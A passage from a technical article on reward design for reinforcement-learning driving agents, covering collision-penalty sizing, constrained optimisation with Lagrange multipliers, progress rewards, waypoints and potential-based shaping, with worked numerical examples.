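One of the seven used the reward function that CARLA's developers published with their simulator in 2017. It gives 1 for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for a collision with the maximum damage, and up to 2 each for driving on the pavement and in the opposite lane. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, if the crashing car ends up fully in the opposite lane, the returns are:

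- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501;
- parked: 0;
- successful drive: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

Under this reward function, wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress.

The returns that Knox and colleagues calculated also show how large each collision penalty would have had to be. The middle column of the table includes all the reward the vehicle loses in the crash, such as through penalties for leaving the lane.

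| Task | Penalty for the crash | Penalty needed to make parking better |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA reward | 2 | 503 |
| CIRL, town driving | 1,100 | 18,000 |
| Town driving by Chen and colleagues | 11 | 663 |
| Highway driving with overtaking (2019) | 10 | about 680 |
| Manoeuvre choice in towns (2020) | 50 | 3,936 |
| Town driving by Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 | 575 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds (2019) | 2,326 | 104 |
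| Junctions by Isele and colleagues | 10 | 0.9 |

The ninth task was the racing game, which had no collision penalty. Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

Most of these penalties are too small because the vehicle receives progress or speed rewards along the whole route but the collision penalty only once. With the CARLA reward, the penalty for a crash halfway along a 10 km route would need to be more than 5,003. Penalties for standing still can also make the collision penalty too small. In the 2020 manoeuvre task, a parked car loses about 3,700, mainly because its speed is below the target, so crashing is better than staying parked even with a fairly large collision penalty.

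### Turning a crash rate into a penalty

A reward function can pass this comparison and still tolerate a very high crash rate. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculate the indifference point, the crash frequency at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If a drive succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the indifference point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

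where each $G$ is the undiscounted return of that drive.

For the junction task by Isele and colleagues, Knox and colleagues assume a path of 20 m and a crossing time of 4 s, or 20 steps. A successful crossing earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway gives −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20 s limit loses 1. The indifference point is

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = 0.835.$$

That is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding half a path for the crossing that ends in a crash gives 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per crash. A car that crashed every 120 m would therefore still earn a higher return than one that never moved.

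LeTS-Drive had the strictest of the nine reward functions, with an indifference point of about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 in the United States travel about 2,000 times as far between crashes.

The time limit also affects the indifference point, although it seems to have little to do with safety. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 s instead of 20 s at junctions with a blocked view, so a parked car loses 3 there instead of 1. If the other returns stay the same, the indifference point falls to 0.05 km per crash, and driving earns a higher return than parking even if one attempt in three ends in a crash.

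A designer can also run the calculation backwards, starting from an acceptable distance per crash $D$ and a route length $L$. The number of successful drives per crash is

$$o = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{D}{L} - 0.5,$$

and solving the indifference equation for the collision penalty $C$ gives

$$C = G_{\text{half}} - G_{\text{parked}} + o\,(G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}).$$

Here $G_{\text{half}}$ is the return from the first half of the drive, before the penalty. For the junction task, this gives 0.9 + 5.06 × 1.8 = 10, the penalty that Isele and colleagues used. When crashes are rare, the first two terms contribute little, so the penalty is roughly the gain from one successful trip times the number of trips per crash.

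Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. On the 20 m path, that is 40 million successful crossings per crash, which gives a penalty of about 72 million. They also cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, which gives a penalty of about 2.2 million.

These figures are too high for a junction task because they spread the crash risk evenly over every 20 m of road. Suppose a car crosses one such junction per kilometre and has half of its crashes there. At 800,000 km per crash, it would make 1.6 million crossings per junction crash, and the penalty would be about 2.9 million.

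The indifference point only concerns the choice between driving and not driving. On the road, the choice is more often between driving faster and driving more carefully. In the junction task, waiting one more second reduces the total reward by 0.05, and colliding instead of arriving reduces it by 11. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a crash by more than 0.45 percentage points, or one crash in 220 crossings. If a designer wants the car to wait a second to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000, the penalty has to be about 5,000.

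### Large penalties and vehicles that refuse to move

A penalty in the millions makes training difficult. PPO implementations often divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. If one drive in 10,000 ends with a penalty of 72 million, the standard deviation is about 720,000. The difference of 1.8 between crossing successfully and staying parked then shrinks to 0.0000025, so the policy learns almost nothing about crossing from that batch.

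Knox and colleagues also discuss the objection that a large penalty can teach a vehicle not to move, because moving lowers the policy's return while it still drives badly. Untrained self-play policies may freeze for the same reason.

The penalty formula shows when this happens. If a fraction $q$ of attempts end in a crash, there are $(1-q)/q$ successes per crash. For the junction task, driving has a higher return than parking only while the penalty is below these values:

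| Attempts that end in a crash | Limit on the penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 1% | 179 |
| 0.1% | 1,799 |
| 0.01% | 17,999 |

With a penalty of 10, a policy that crashes in half of its attempts would earn a higher return by staying parked. The agent can still learn to drive if random exploration keeps the car moving long enough for the crash rate to fall.

One remedy, suggested by Knox and colleagues, is to fix the true penalty in advance, start training with a much smaller one and increase it as the policy improves. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the reward function again has the same best policies as the original task. A designer could use the table to schedule the increases, for example by keeping the penalty at half the limit for the crash rate measured so far.

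*MILER* raises its penalties linearly early in training, regardless of how well the policy is doing. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also reduces the reward for progress. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 over the schedule, it multiplies the collision and off-road penalties by $1+(\lambda-1)\rho$ and the progress reward by $1-\rho$. If $\lambda$ is 5, the penalties have tripled and the progress reward has halved by the midpoint. By the end, the penalties are five times their starting values and the progress reward is zero. The vehicles first learn to head for their goals, and collisions are penalized more heavily once they can.

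If the learner reuses old experience, as a deep Q-network does, the program should store whether a collision happened and recalculate the reward with the current penalty. Otherwise, early crashes stay in memory with their original small penalties.

Another remedy is to start from a policy that can already drive. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) further trains a planner with a reward equal to its rate of progress if it avoids a collision and −1 if it doesn't. The reward includes progress because a planner could otherwise avoid collisions by crawling. If a full drive earns 1 and a parked car earns 0, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when there is one crash for every successful drive. That is a very lenient standard, but the planner doesn't have to learn driving from this reward alone, because training also penalizes it for deviating too far from a reference policy.

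*MindDrive* (2025) reports that adding a collision penalty to a policy trained by imitation raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points but made the policy noticeably worse at overtaking. Starting from a competent policy can prevent freezing, but it may not remove the conflict between caution and progress.

### Why a lenient penalty can still produce few crashes

Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play rewards also favour crashing over staying parked, since a vehicle that collides and still arrives receives 0.25. Even so, fewer than 1% of their vehicles collided in tests, because arriving without a collision earns 1.

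A vehicle that can arrive with or without a collision gains 0.75 by avoiding it. A collision is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of arriving by more than 75 percentage points, as it might for a vehicle that is running out of time. A detour rarely delays arrival enough to change this. At a discount factor of 0.99, a delay would have to last 138 steps to reduce the value of arriving by 0.75, and the scenes last only 91 steps.

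Wu, Wei and colleagues tested different penalties in a similar task in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026). They used PPO to train three self-play policies on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and equal penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

| Each penalty | Collided | Left the road | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.6% | 95.6% |
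| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

The higher success rate may not mean that more vehicles reached their goals, because Wu and colleagues define success elsewhere in the paper as arriving without a collision or leaving the road. The table shows that only 0.2% of vehicles failed under the largest penalty, so it didn't make them freeze. Because both penalties changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

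With a penalty of 3, a vehicle that collides and still arrives receives −2, so the indifference point is two successful drives per crash. The measured collision rate rounded to zero, so the indifference point poorly predicts how often a trained vehicle will crash. It describes the crash rate at which driving would earn the same reward as staying parked if no safer way to drive existed, for example on a blocked road or shortly before a time limit. It is still worth setting the penalty high enough that a vehicle that crashes and then arrives scores below a parked one, because these situations occur and the larger penalty had no visible disadvantage in this experiment.

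The low collision rates also depend on the surrounding traffic. In self-play, the same penalty makes every vehicle careful, so each benefits from the others' caution. Wu and colleagues tested the policy trained with a penalty of 0.5 in scenes they had generated to provoke dangerous encounters. It collided in 0.92% of scenes when the other vehicles used the policy trained with the largest penalty, and in 4.16% when they used the one trained with the smallest. Wu and colleagues fitted the scenes to each combination of policies, so the increase reflects both the other drivers and the starting positions.

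The same policy came close to a collision, with a time to collision below 3 s, in up to 14% of these scenes. A penalty that applies only to contact does not discourage such near misses.

### Making the penalty depend on severity

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) criticises flat penalties because a minor bump receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A flat penalty also gives the vehicle no incentive to brake once a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h, 12 m from an obstacle, can slow to about 35 km/h before impact by braking at 4 m/s², which would make the crash much less severe but leave the penalty unchanged.

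Scaling the penalty with speed solves this problem. Sisask and colleagues subtract

$$C\,(1+0.1v)$$

for hitting another vehicle, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed in m/s and $C$ is a random value between 0 and 1. LeTS-Drive subtracts $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ instead. The table shows how many times larger each penalty is than for contact at almost zero speed.

| Speed at impact | Sisask and colleagues | LeTS-Drive |
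|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 km/h | 1.6 | 63 |
| 35 km/h | 2.0 | 190 |
| 50 km/h | 2.4 | 387 |

Braking from 50 to 35 km/h reduces the penalty by about 17% with the linear formula and by about half with the squared one. Squared speed is proportional to the vehicle's kinetic energy, so it is the better physical measure of severity. But it produces a much wider range of penalties, so a few fast crashes can dominate a training batch. The constant 0.5 gives even very slow contact a penalty.

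Most of LeTS-Drive's strictness comes from the speed term in its collision penalty. At the average speed of 1.35 m/s, the penalty is 2,326 and the return from a crash is about −2,342. Knox and colleagues report a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed term, but their indifference point of 1 km per crash matches −2,342. Without the speed term, the indifference point would be 0.2 km per crash.

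When the penalty varies, $C$ in the penalty formula is the average penalty over all crashes. Suppose a designer needs an average of 5,000 and expects crashes at about 20 km/h. If the penalty has the form $k(v^2+0.5)$, $k$ should be about 160. If the trained vehicle mostly crashes at lower speeds, the average penalty is smaller than intended, and $k$ may need to increase.

Both formulas use the ego vehicle's own speed, so the penalty can be out of proportion to the severity of the collision. If another car hits a stationary ego vehicle at 60 km/h, the ego vehicle receives the smallest possible penalty. If two cars travelling in the same direction at 100 and 95 km/h touch, the faster one receives a very large penalty even though their relative speed is only 5 km/h. Relative speed measures the impact better, but using it also penalizes the ego vehicle heavily for collisions that another driver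 caused.

Excusing the ego vehicle from those collisions can also excuse it from collisions it causes. Wu and colleagues attribute a collision to the ego vehicle if the contact is at its front edge and it is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. They use this rule to generate test scenes. If the same rule determined penalties, the ego vehicle could cut in front of another car and get hit from behind without a penalty.

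The penalty can also depend on what the vehicle hits. CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for other objects, such as trees and poles. Suppose a car has a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 30% chance of hitting a parked car if it swerves. With a flat penalty of 10, staying has the smaller expected penalty, 0.5 instead of 3. Raising the penalty for hitting a pedestrian to 100 increases the expected penalty for staying to 5, so swerving becomes the better choice. The policy can learn this difference only if its observations distinguish pedestrians from parked cars.

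Some reward functions base the collision penalty on the damage caused. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, this works in simulation, but damage is extremely difficult to calculate in real situations. They recommend a penalty that depends on the collision's severity and the type of road user, and a separate term for risk before contact.

### Limiting the collision rate instead

All these methods require the designer to choose a penalty. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer choose an acceptable collision rate instead. It adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the ordinary MDP. If the cost is 1 for a drive with a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is the fraction of drives in which policy $\pi$ collides. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return, the task is

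$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method. It combines the return and the limit in one expression,

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ cannot be negative. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so training the policy on this expression is the same as training it with a collision penalty of $\lambda$. After each batch of drives, the program compares the measured collision rate $\hat{J}_C$ with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

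$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C-d)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 1%, the step size $\eta$ is 100 and the multiplier is 10. If 5% of drives end in a collision, the multiplier rises to 14. If the rate in a later batch is 0.5%, the multiplier falls by 0.5. A vehicle that stops moving satisfies the limit, so the multiplier falls until driving again has a higher return than standing still. The vehicle can then resume practising, if it still tries moving from time to time.

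Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues tested this approach on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark based on recorded scenes, in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). They took a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text and first trained it to imitate human drivers. The model plans the next 4 s of driving, which the benchmark then simulates. They set separate 1% limits on at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The main reward combined progress, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision.

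Most of their policies were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead samples several plans for the same scene and scores each one against the group's average. The table compares fixed weights, limits, and the benchmark's overall score as a reward. Progress is measured relative to a rule-based planner, and the collision and progress results are for real scenes.

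| Training after imitation | At-fault collisions | Progress | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 9.2% | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights | 6.8% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 10.3% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO, overall score as reward | 5.6% | 0.862 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
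| GRPO with limits | 4.3% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with limits | 1.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Fixed weights made the vehicle faster but led to more collisions than imitation alone. Using the overall score as a reward had the same effect. That score falls to zero after any serious violation, so a plan with a collision scores no worse than one that only leaves the road. Girgis and colleagues explain that the learner gets little guidance once the score is zero.

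With PPO, the limits cut collisions from 5.6% to 1.4%, but progress also fell from 0.862 to 0.721. With GRPO, they reduced collisions only slightly compared with imitation. Most of the improvement came from staying in the drivable area, which the policy did in 93% of scenes, up from 79%. Neither policy met the 1% collision limit in these tests, which used particularly challenging scenes, so enforcing a limit during training doesn't guarantee the same rate elsewhere.

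The experiment does not prove that limits lead to better driving than any fixed penalty could. The hand-tuned weights were 0.8 for staying in the drivable area and only 0.1 for avoiding collisions, and a larger collision weight might have worked better. The multiplier's advantage is that the program can adjust it during training. In the GRPO run, the weight on collisions rose sharply after about 2,500 steps, when the vehicle had largely learned to stay in the drivable area but was colliding more often.

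Girgis and colleagues also found that the way GRPO scales its scores can distort the multipliers. Suppose one plan in a group of eight collides. The standard deviation of the collision cost is then 0.33, while that of progress might be only 0.05. If the program adds the two with equal weights before scaling, collisions influence the update more than six times as strongly as progress. Scaling each term separately before adding them gives both the intended weight. With limits in place, this change raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 in real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in synthetic ones.

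A smaller study, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found less benefit. In its CARLA tests, the collision rate was 0.262 with ordinary PPO and 0.233 with PPO plus a multiplier. The reported spread was about 0.1 for each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A limit on the average collision rate can also hide dangerous situations. A vehicle that crosses 99 junctions safely and always crashes at the hundredth meets a 1% limit if it encounters all 100 equally often. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises using a single multiplier for all states for this reason. Designers can set separate limits for different kinds of junction, but they then need enough test drives through each kind to measure its collision rate.

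The vehicle may also collide as often as the limit allows. In a simple grid task by Girgis and colleagues, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava too often. As the multipliers adjusted, its violations rose towards the permitted 1%. An ordinary penalty still discourages collisions below the limit, whereas the multiplier can fall to zero. Setting a minimum value for the multiplier would continue to discourage them to some extent.

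Very low limits are hard to enforce because crashes become too rare to measure. With a limit of one crash in 1.6 million crossings and batches of 10,000 crossings, a vehicle at the limit would crash about once in 160 batches. The multiplier would fall slightly after nearly every batch and jump after each crash. A designer could average the crash rate over many more crossings, but the policy would keep changing in the meantime. For limits near human crash rates, it is more practical to use the multiplier while crashes are common and then hold the penalty at a high fixed value.

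## Rewarding arrival and progress without creating loopholes

If a reward function only penalises collisions, the best policy is to stay parked, so the designer also has to reward getting somewhere. The most direct way is a single reward for reaching the destination, like the reward of 1 for arrival in the crossing example.

### What counts as arriving

The simulator needs an exact test for arrival, usually a distance from the destination. The self-play vehicles in GPUDrive have to come within 2 m, and Sisask and colleagues choose the radius at random between 1 and 3 m.

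If arrival only requires being within some radius of the destination, the vehicle can arrive at any speed. When the simulator then removes the vehicle, as GPUDrive does, braking for the destination only delays the reward. A gentle stop from 50 km/h takes 4.6 s over 32 m, while a car that doesn't brake covers the same distance in 2.3 s. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.1 s steps, the extra 23 steps reduce the value of the arrival reward by about 21%, so the policy learns to drive through its destination at full speed. Counting an arrival only when the vehicle is moving slower than 1 m/s, for example, prevents this.

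Defining arrival by a radius also leaves heading unchecked. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a vehicle trained only to reach its destination safely may do so in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. With lanes 3.5 m wide, a radius of 4 m includes the centre of the oncoming lane. The designer can also require the right lane and a heading close to the lane's direction, but each extra condition makes arrival harder to achieve by chance.

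As with collisions, a simulator can miss an arrival that happens between two checks. If it checked every 0.5 s, it would detect only 58% of cars driving at 50 km/h straight through the center of a 2 m radius circle around the destination. The simulator can avoid this by measuring the shortest distance from the destination to the car's path since the last check.

The designer also has to decide what happens after a vehicle arrives. If the vehicle stays in the simulation, the program should give the reward only once. A car that received 1 for every step inside the radius could park there and collect a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Giving the vehicle a new destination keeps it driving, but the policy never learns to stop unless the arrival test requires a stop. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues let each scene continue until every vehicle has arrived, and exclude each vehicle's steps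 after its arrival from the training data.

### Why chance rarely leads to the destination

An arrival reward gives the learner no guidance before the first arrival. Suppose a car keeps to its lane but picks one of three exits at random at each junction. It has a 1 in 243 chance of following a given route with five junctions, and a 1 in 59,049 chance with ten. Discounting weakens the reward further. At 10 m/s, a car takes 500 steps of 0.1 s to reach a destination 500 m away, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an arrival reward of 1 is worth 0.007 at the start.

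Short drives avoid most of this problem. In the 9 s Waymo scenes, the arrival reward keeps at least 40% of its weight after discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used such scenes with a reward of 1 for arriving, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. After 20 billion steps of self-play, 96.7% of vehicles in unseen scenes arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

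The designer can also choose which scenes the policy practises on. One of the rules that Koprulu and colleagues tested prioritises scenes with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of vehicles that arrive. The value is 0.25 if half of them arrive and 0.01 if 99% do, so the policy spends less time on scenes it has mastered. With 1,000 training scenes, prioritising scenes instead of selecting them at random let the policy reach a 99% success rate in tests a billion steps earlier and cut the training time by 77%. This method does not change the reward function, so it cannot add a loophole to it.

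### Measuring progress

For longer drives, designers usually add a reward along the way. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues lists several options, including time penalties, speed, distance travelled and distance to the destination. To compare them, suppose the destination is 500 m away, the car drives at 10 m/s, and the time limit is 100 s. In the table, the time penalty is 0.01 per second, 500 m of distance is worth 1, and there is no arrival reward. The circling car's path has a radius of 20 m.

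| Reward | Drive to the destination | Stay parked | Drive in circles | Drive away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Speed, or distance travelled | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Metres closer, ignoring metres further away | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Metres closer minus metres further away | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The time penalty favours arriving, but a car that stops 10 m short gets the same return as one that never left, so the penalty doesn't help the policy find the destination. It can also give a crash a higher return than a long wait.

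Rewarding speed makes circling and driving away twice as valuable as arriving, because arriving ends the drive. Abouelazm and colleagues say a major problem with speed rewards is that they also reward driving the wrong way. Some designers instead penalise deviations from a target speed, typically the speed limit. If traffic is moving at 20 km/h and the target is 50 km/h, the car is penalised at every step unless it overtakes. Others reward acceleration, but if braking has no matching penalty, a car can collect that reward repeatedly by slowing down and speeding up again.

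The third row describes a mistake from the first experiments in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 m. In the example above, each lap takes the car 40 m closer to the goal and then 40 m further away, so it earns 0.08 per lap. After 157 s, circling would have earned more than arriving. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers they reviewed, perhaps because designers had adjusted their rewards until such behaviour disappeared.

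Penalising each metre the car moves away from its destination removes the incentive to circle, but straight-line distance can still be a poor measure of progress. Suppose the destination is 200 m away across a river and the only bridge is 600 m upstream. By the time the car reaches the bridge, its straight-line distance has grown from 200 to 632 m. With a reward of 1 per metre closer and no discounting, the rewards for the whole trip still add up to 200. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.1 s steps, however, the gains have almost no weight because they come after more than 600 steps. The trip is then worth about −36, so the car does better by staying on the riverbank.

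Abouelazm and colleagues therefore consider distance along the route more appropriate, but the program then has to handle changes of route carefully. Suppose a car with 300 m to go misses its turn, and the new route is 900 m long. The total stays correct if the program counts the extra 600 m as negative progress. If it restarts the measurement instead, the car can keep driving round the block and missing the turn, gaining 600 m of progress each time, until time runs out.

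### Waypoints

Waypoints divide a route into short segments. Sisask and colleagues plan up to eight per vehicle, on average 5 s apart at the speed limit, and give a reward of 0.25 for reaching each one. Because each waypoint is rewarded only once, a vehicle gets no further reward for circling it.

A car can still miss a waypoint, for example by steering around a parked van that covers it. If the program activates the next waypoint only when the car has reached the current one, the missed waypoint blocks all later rewards. With six waypoints left, including the missed one, turning round in the road to reach it would earn up to 1.5 before discounting. The designer can count a waypoint as passed once the car crosses a line drawn across the road, to avoid encouraging such turns.

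In CARLA, the policies trained by Sisask and colleagues left the planned route in 45% of scenarios by driving in the wrong direction at a junction. This often seemed to happen when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the waypoint. In one case, the car began to turn right towards the waypoint and then returned to the main road.

The reward function also gives 0.00025 per 0.1 s step for moving at 2.5 m/s or more in the direction of the lane, whether or not that lane leads to the destination. A car would need 100 s to collect as much from this term as from one waypoint, so the term probably didn't cause the wrong turns. A separate penalty for driving against the lane direction is up to about 0.025 per step. At the maximum, it cancels the reward for one waypoint in one second.

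### Half a trip

Knox and colleagues consider whether progress could be part of the objective itself. If $\ell_t$ is the remaining route length after step $t$, the progress in that step is

$$\frac{\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t}{\ell_0},$$

which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. (The formula in their paper has the two distances in the numerator the wrong way round.)

Knox and colleagues compare a service that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5 in route completion, but they would much rather have the second for their own commutes. A passenger whose trip is cancelled can make other plans at home, but one left halfway may be stranded.

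Suppose one service always stops after a fraction $f$ of the route and earns $f$ per trip. Another completes a fraction $q$ of its trips and earns nothing on the rest, so with an arrival reward $A$ it averages $q(1+A)$. When $f = q = 0.5$, the two tie without an arrival reward, and any positive $A$ makes the second service better. If the first service instead stops after 90% of the route and $q$ is still 0.5, $A$ has to be more than 0.8.

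Even then, equal stretches of road have equal value, which is rarely true for a passenger. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is usually least useful when it is far from both the start and the destination. Its usefulness also depends on the purpose of the trip, since being left short of a pharmacy matters more to someone who urgently needs medicine than to someone who wants a snack.

### Shaping in published driving tasks

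A designer can reward progress for its own sake or only to help the policy learn to reach the destination. The second use is called reward shaping. It is risky because training maximises the total reward and so treats the shaping reward as part of the objective.

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed shaped the reward, for example by rewarding overtaking or penalising lane changes. They examined eight of the 13 in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

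One of those two, a study of a racing game, found that its reward for staying near the centre of the track kept the car there even where another line would have been faster. In a 90° bend with a radius of 30 m at the centre and a track 10 m wide, a line that uses the full width has a radius of about 59 m. With the same grip, a car can take that line 40% faster than the centre line. More training would not have fixed the problem, because the reward itself favoured the centre.

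Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from the shaping reward and reporting the return with and without shaping. If the shaped return rises while the true return stalls or falls, the agent has started to optimize the shaping reward instead of the true reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough score of how promising it is, and adds

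$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate potential-based shaping with a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Every step earns −1, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each step forwards, one step forwards and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step back loses the 3 that the step forwards gained. The round trip then earns −2, as it did without shaping.

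This works for any path because the shaping rewards cancel:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the drive never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the drive ends, the designer must set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the drive began. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, even though looping cannot raise the total.

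The Bellman equation gives the same result for single actions. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + F + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so the optimal values there are $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. In the river example, with minus the straight-line distance as the potential, crossing the bridge and waiting on the bank both receive a shaping reward of 200, so the choice between them depends only on the other rewards.

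The original CARLA reward shows the effect of setting the final potential to zero. It gives 1 per metre of progress, which equals potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$ and the distance covered as the potential, except that the car keeps the reward when the drive ends. The car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route therefore kept its 500. Setting the final potential to zero would subtract those 500 at the crash, but it would also subtract all 1,000 on arrival, and this reward function has no separate arrival reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the reward before shaping, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

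### A trap with distance as the potential

Minus the remaining distance is an obvious choice of potential. With 500 m left and $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that stands still receives

$$0.99\times(-500) + 500 = +5$$

at every step. Driving 1 m forwards earns 5.99 and reversing 1 m earns 4.01. Standing still for ever adds up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, the same shaping total as driving to the destination, so the best policy doesn't change.

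The balance no longer holds if the program treats a time limit as a termination and counts nothing after it. Suppose 100 steps remain, a collision carries a penalty of 10, and the car can either stand still or hit a wall immediately. The crash ends the drive, so the potential rises from −500 to 0 and the car receives 500 − 10 = 490.

| Choice | Correct return | Return if the time limit counts as a termination |
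|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 500 | 317 |
| Crash at once | 490 | 490 |

The mistake lowers the value of standing still by 183, so the crash looks better whenever the collision penalty is below 183. Dividing the distance by the route length of 500 m reduces the error to 0.37, so a penalty of 10 outweighs it. Bootstrapping at the time limit removes the error.

Müller and Kudenko instead apply the zero-potential rule at the cut-off as well. This restores the correct total, but the car in the example would receive a reward of 500 in its last step just for being where it was when time ran out. In a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step, they added a large negative constant to the potentials, so every episode ended with a large reward. In some runs the agent found the goal quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The problem did not appear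 when they trained deep Q-networks on a task with a car in a valley.

The +5 can also mislead the policy early in training. If all value estimates start at zero, reversing produces a positive reward, so the policy may repeat it until it has tried driving forwards. Müller and Kudenko show that a negative potential rewards any retreat smaller than $|\Phi|(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 5.05 m per step here.

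Using the distance covered as the potential reverses the problem. After 500 m, the car must advance more than 5.05 m per step to receive a positive shaping reward, which means driving faster than 180 km/h with 0.1 s steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lowers that speed to 18 km/h, and with no discounting the problem disappears.

The best potential is the optimal value $V^*(s)$. On average, the best action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every worse action has a negative one. A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train a policy, but an estimate helps to choose the potential's scale. With a time penalty of 0.01 per step, an arrival reward of 1 and no discounting, a car 500 steps from its destination has a value of 1 − 5 = −4. A potential of −500 in that state would be far too large in magnitude.

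A good potential mainly gives the learner a better starting point. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* (2003), Eric Wiewiora proved that in tabular Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial value estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, and that leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't guarantee faster learning.

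### When designers give up the guarantee

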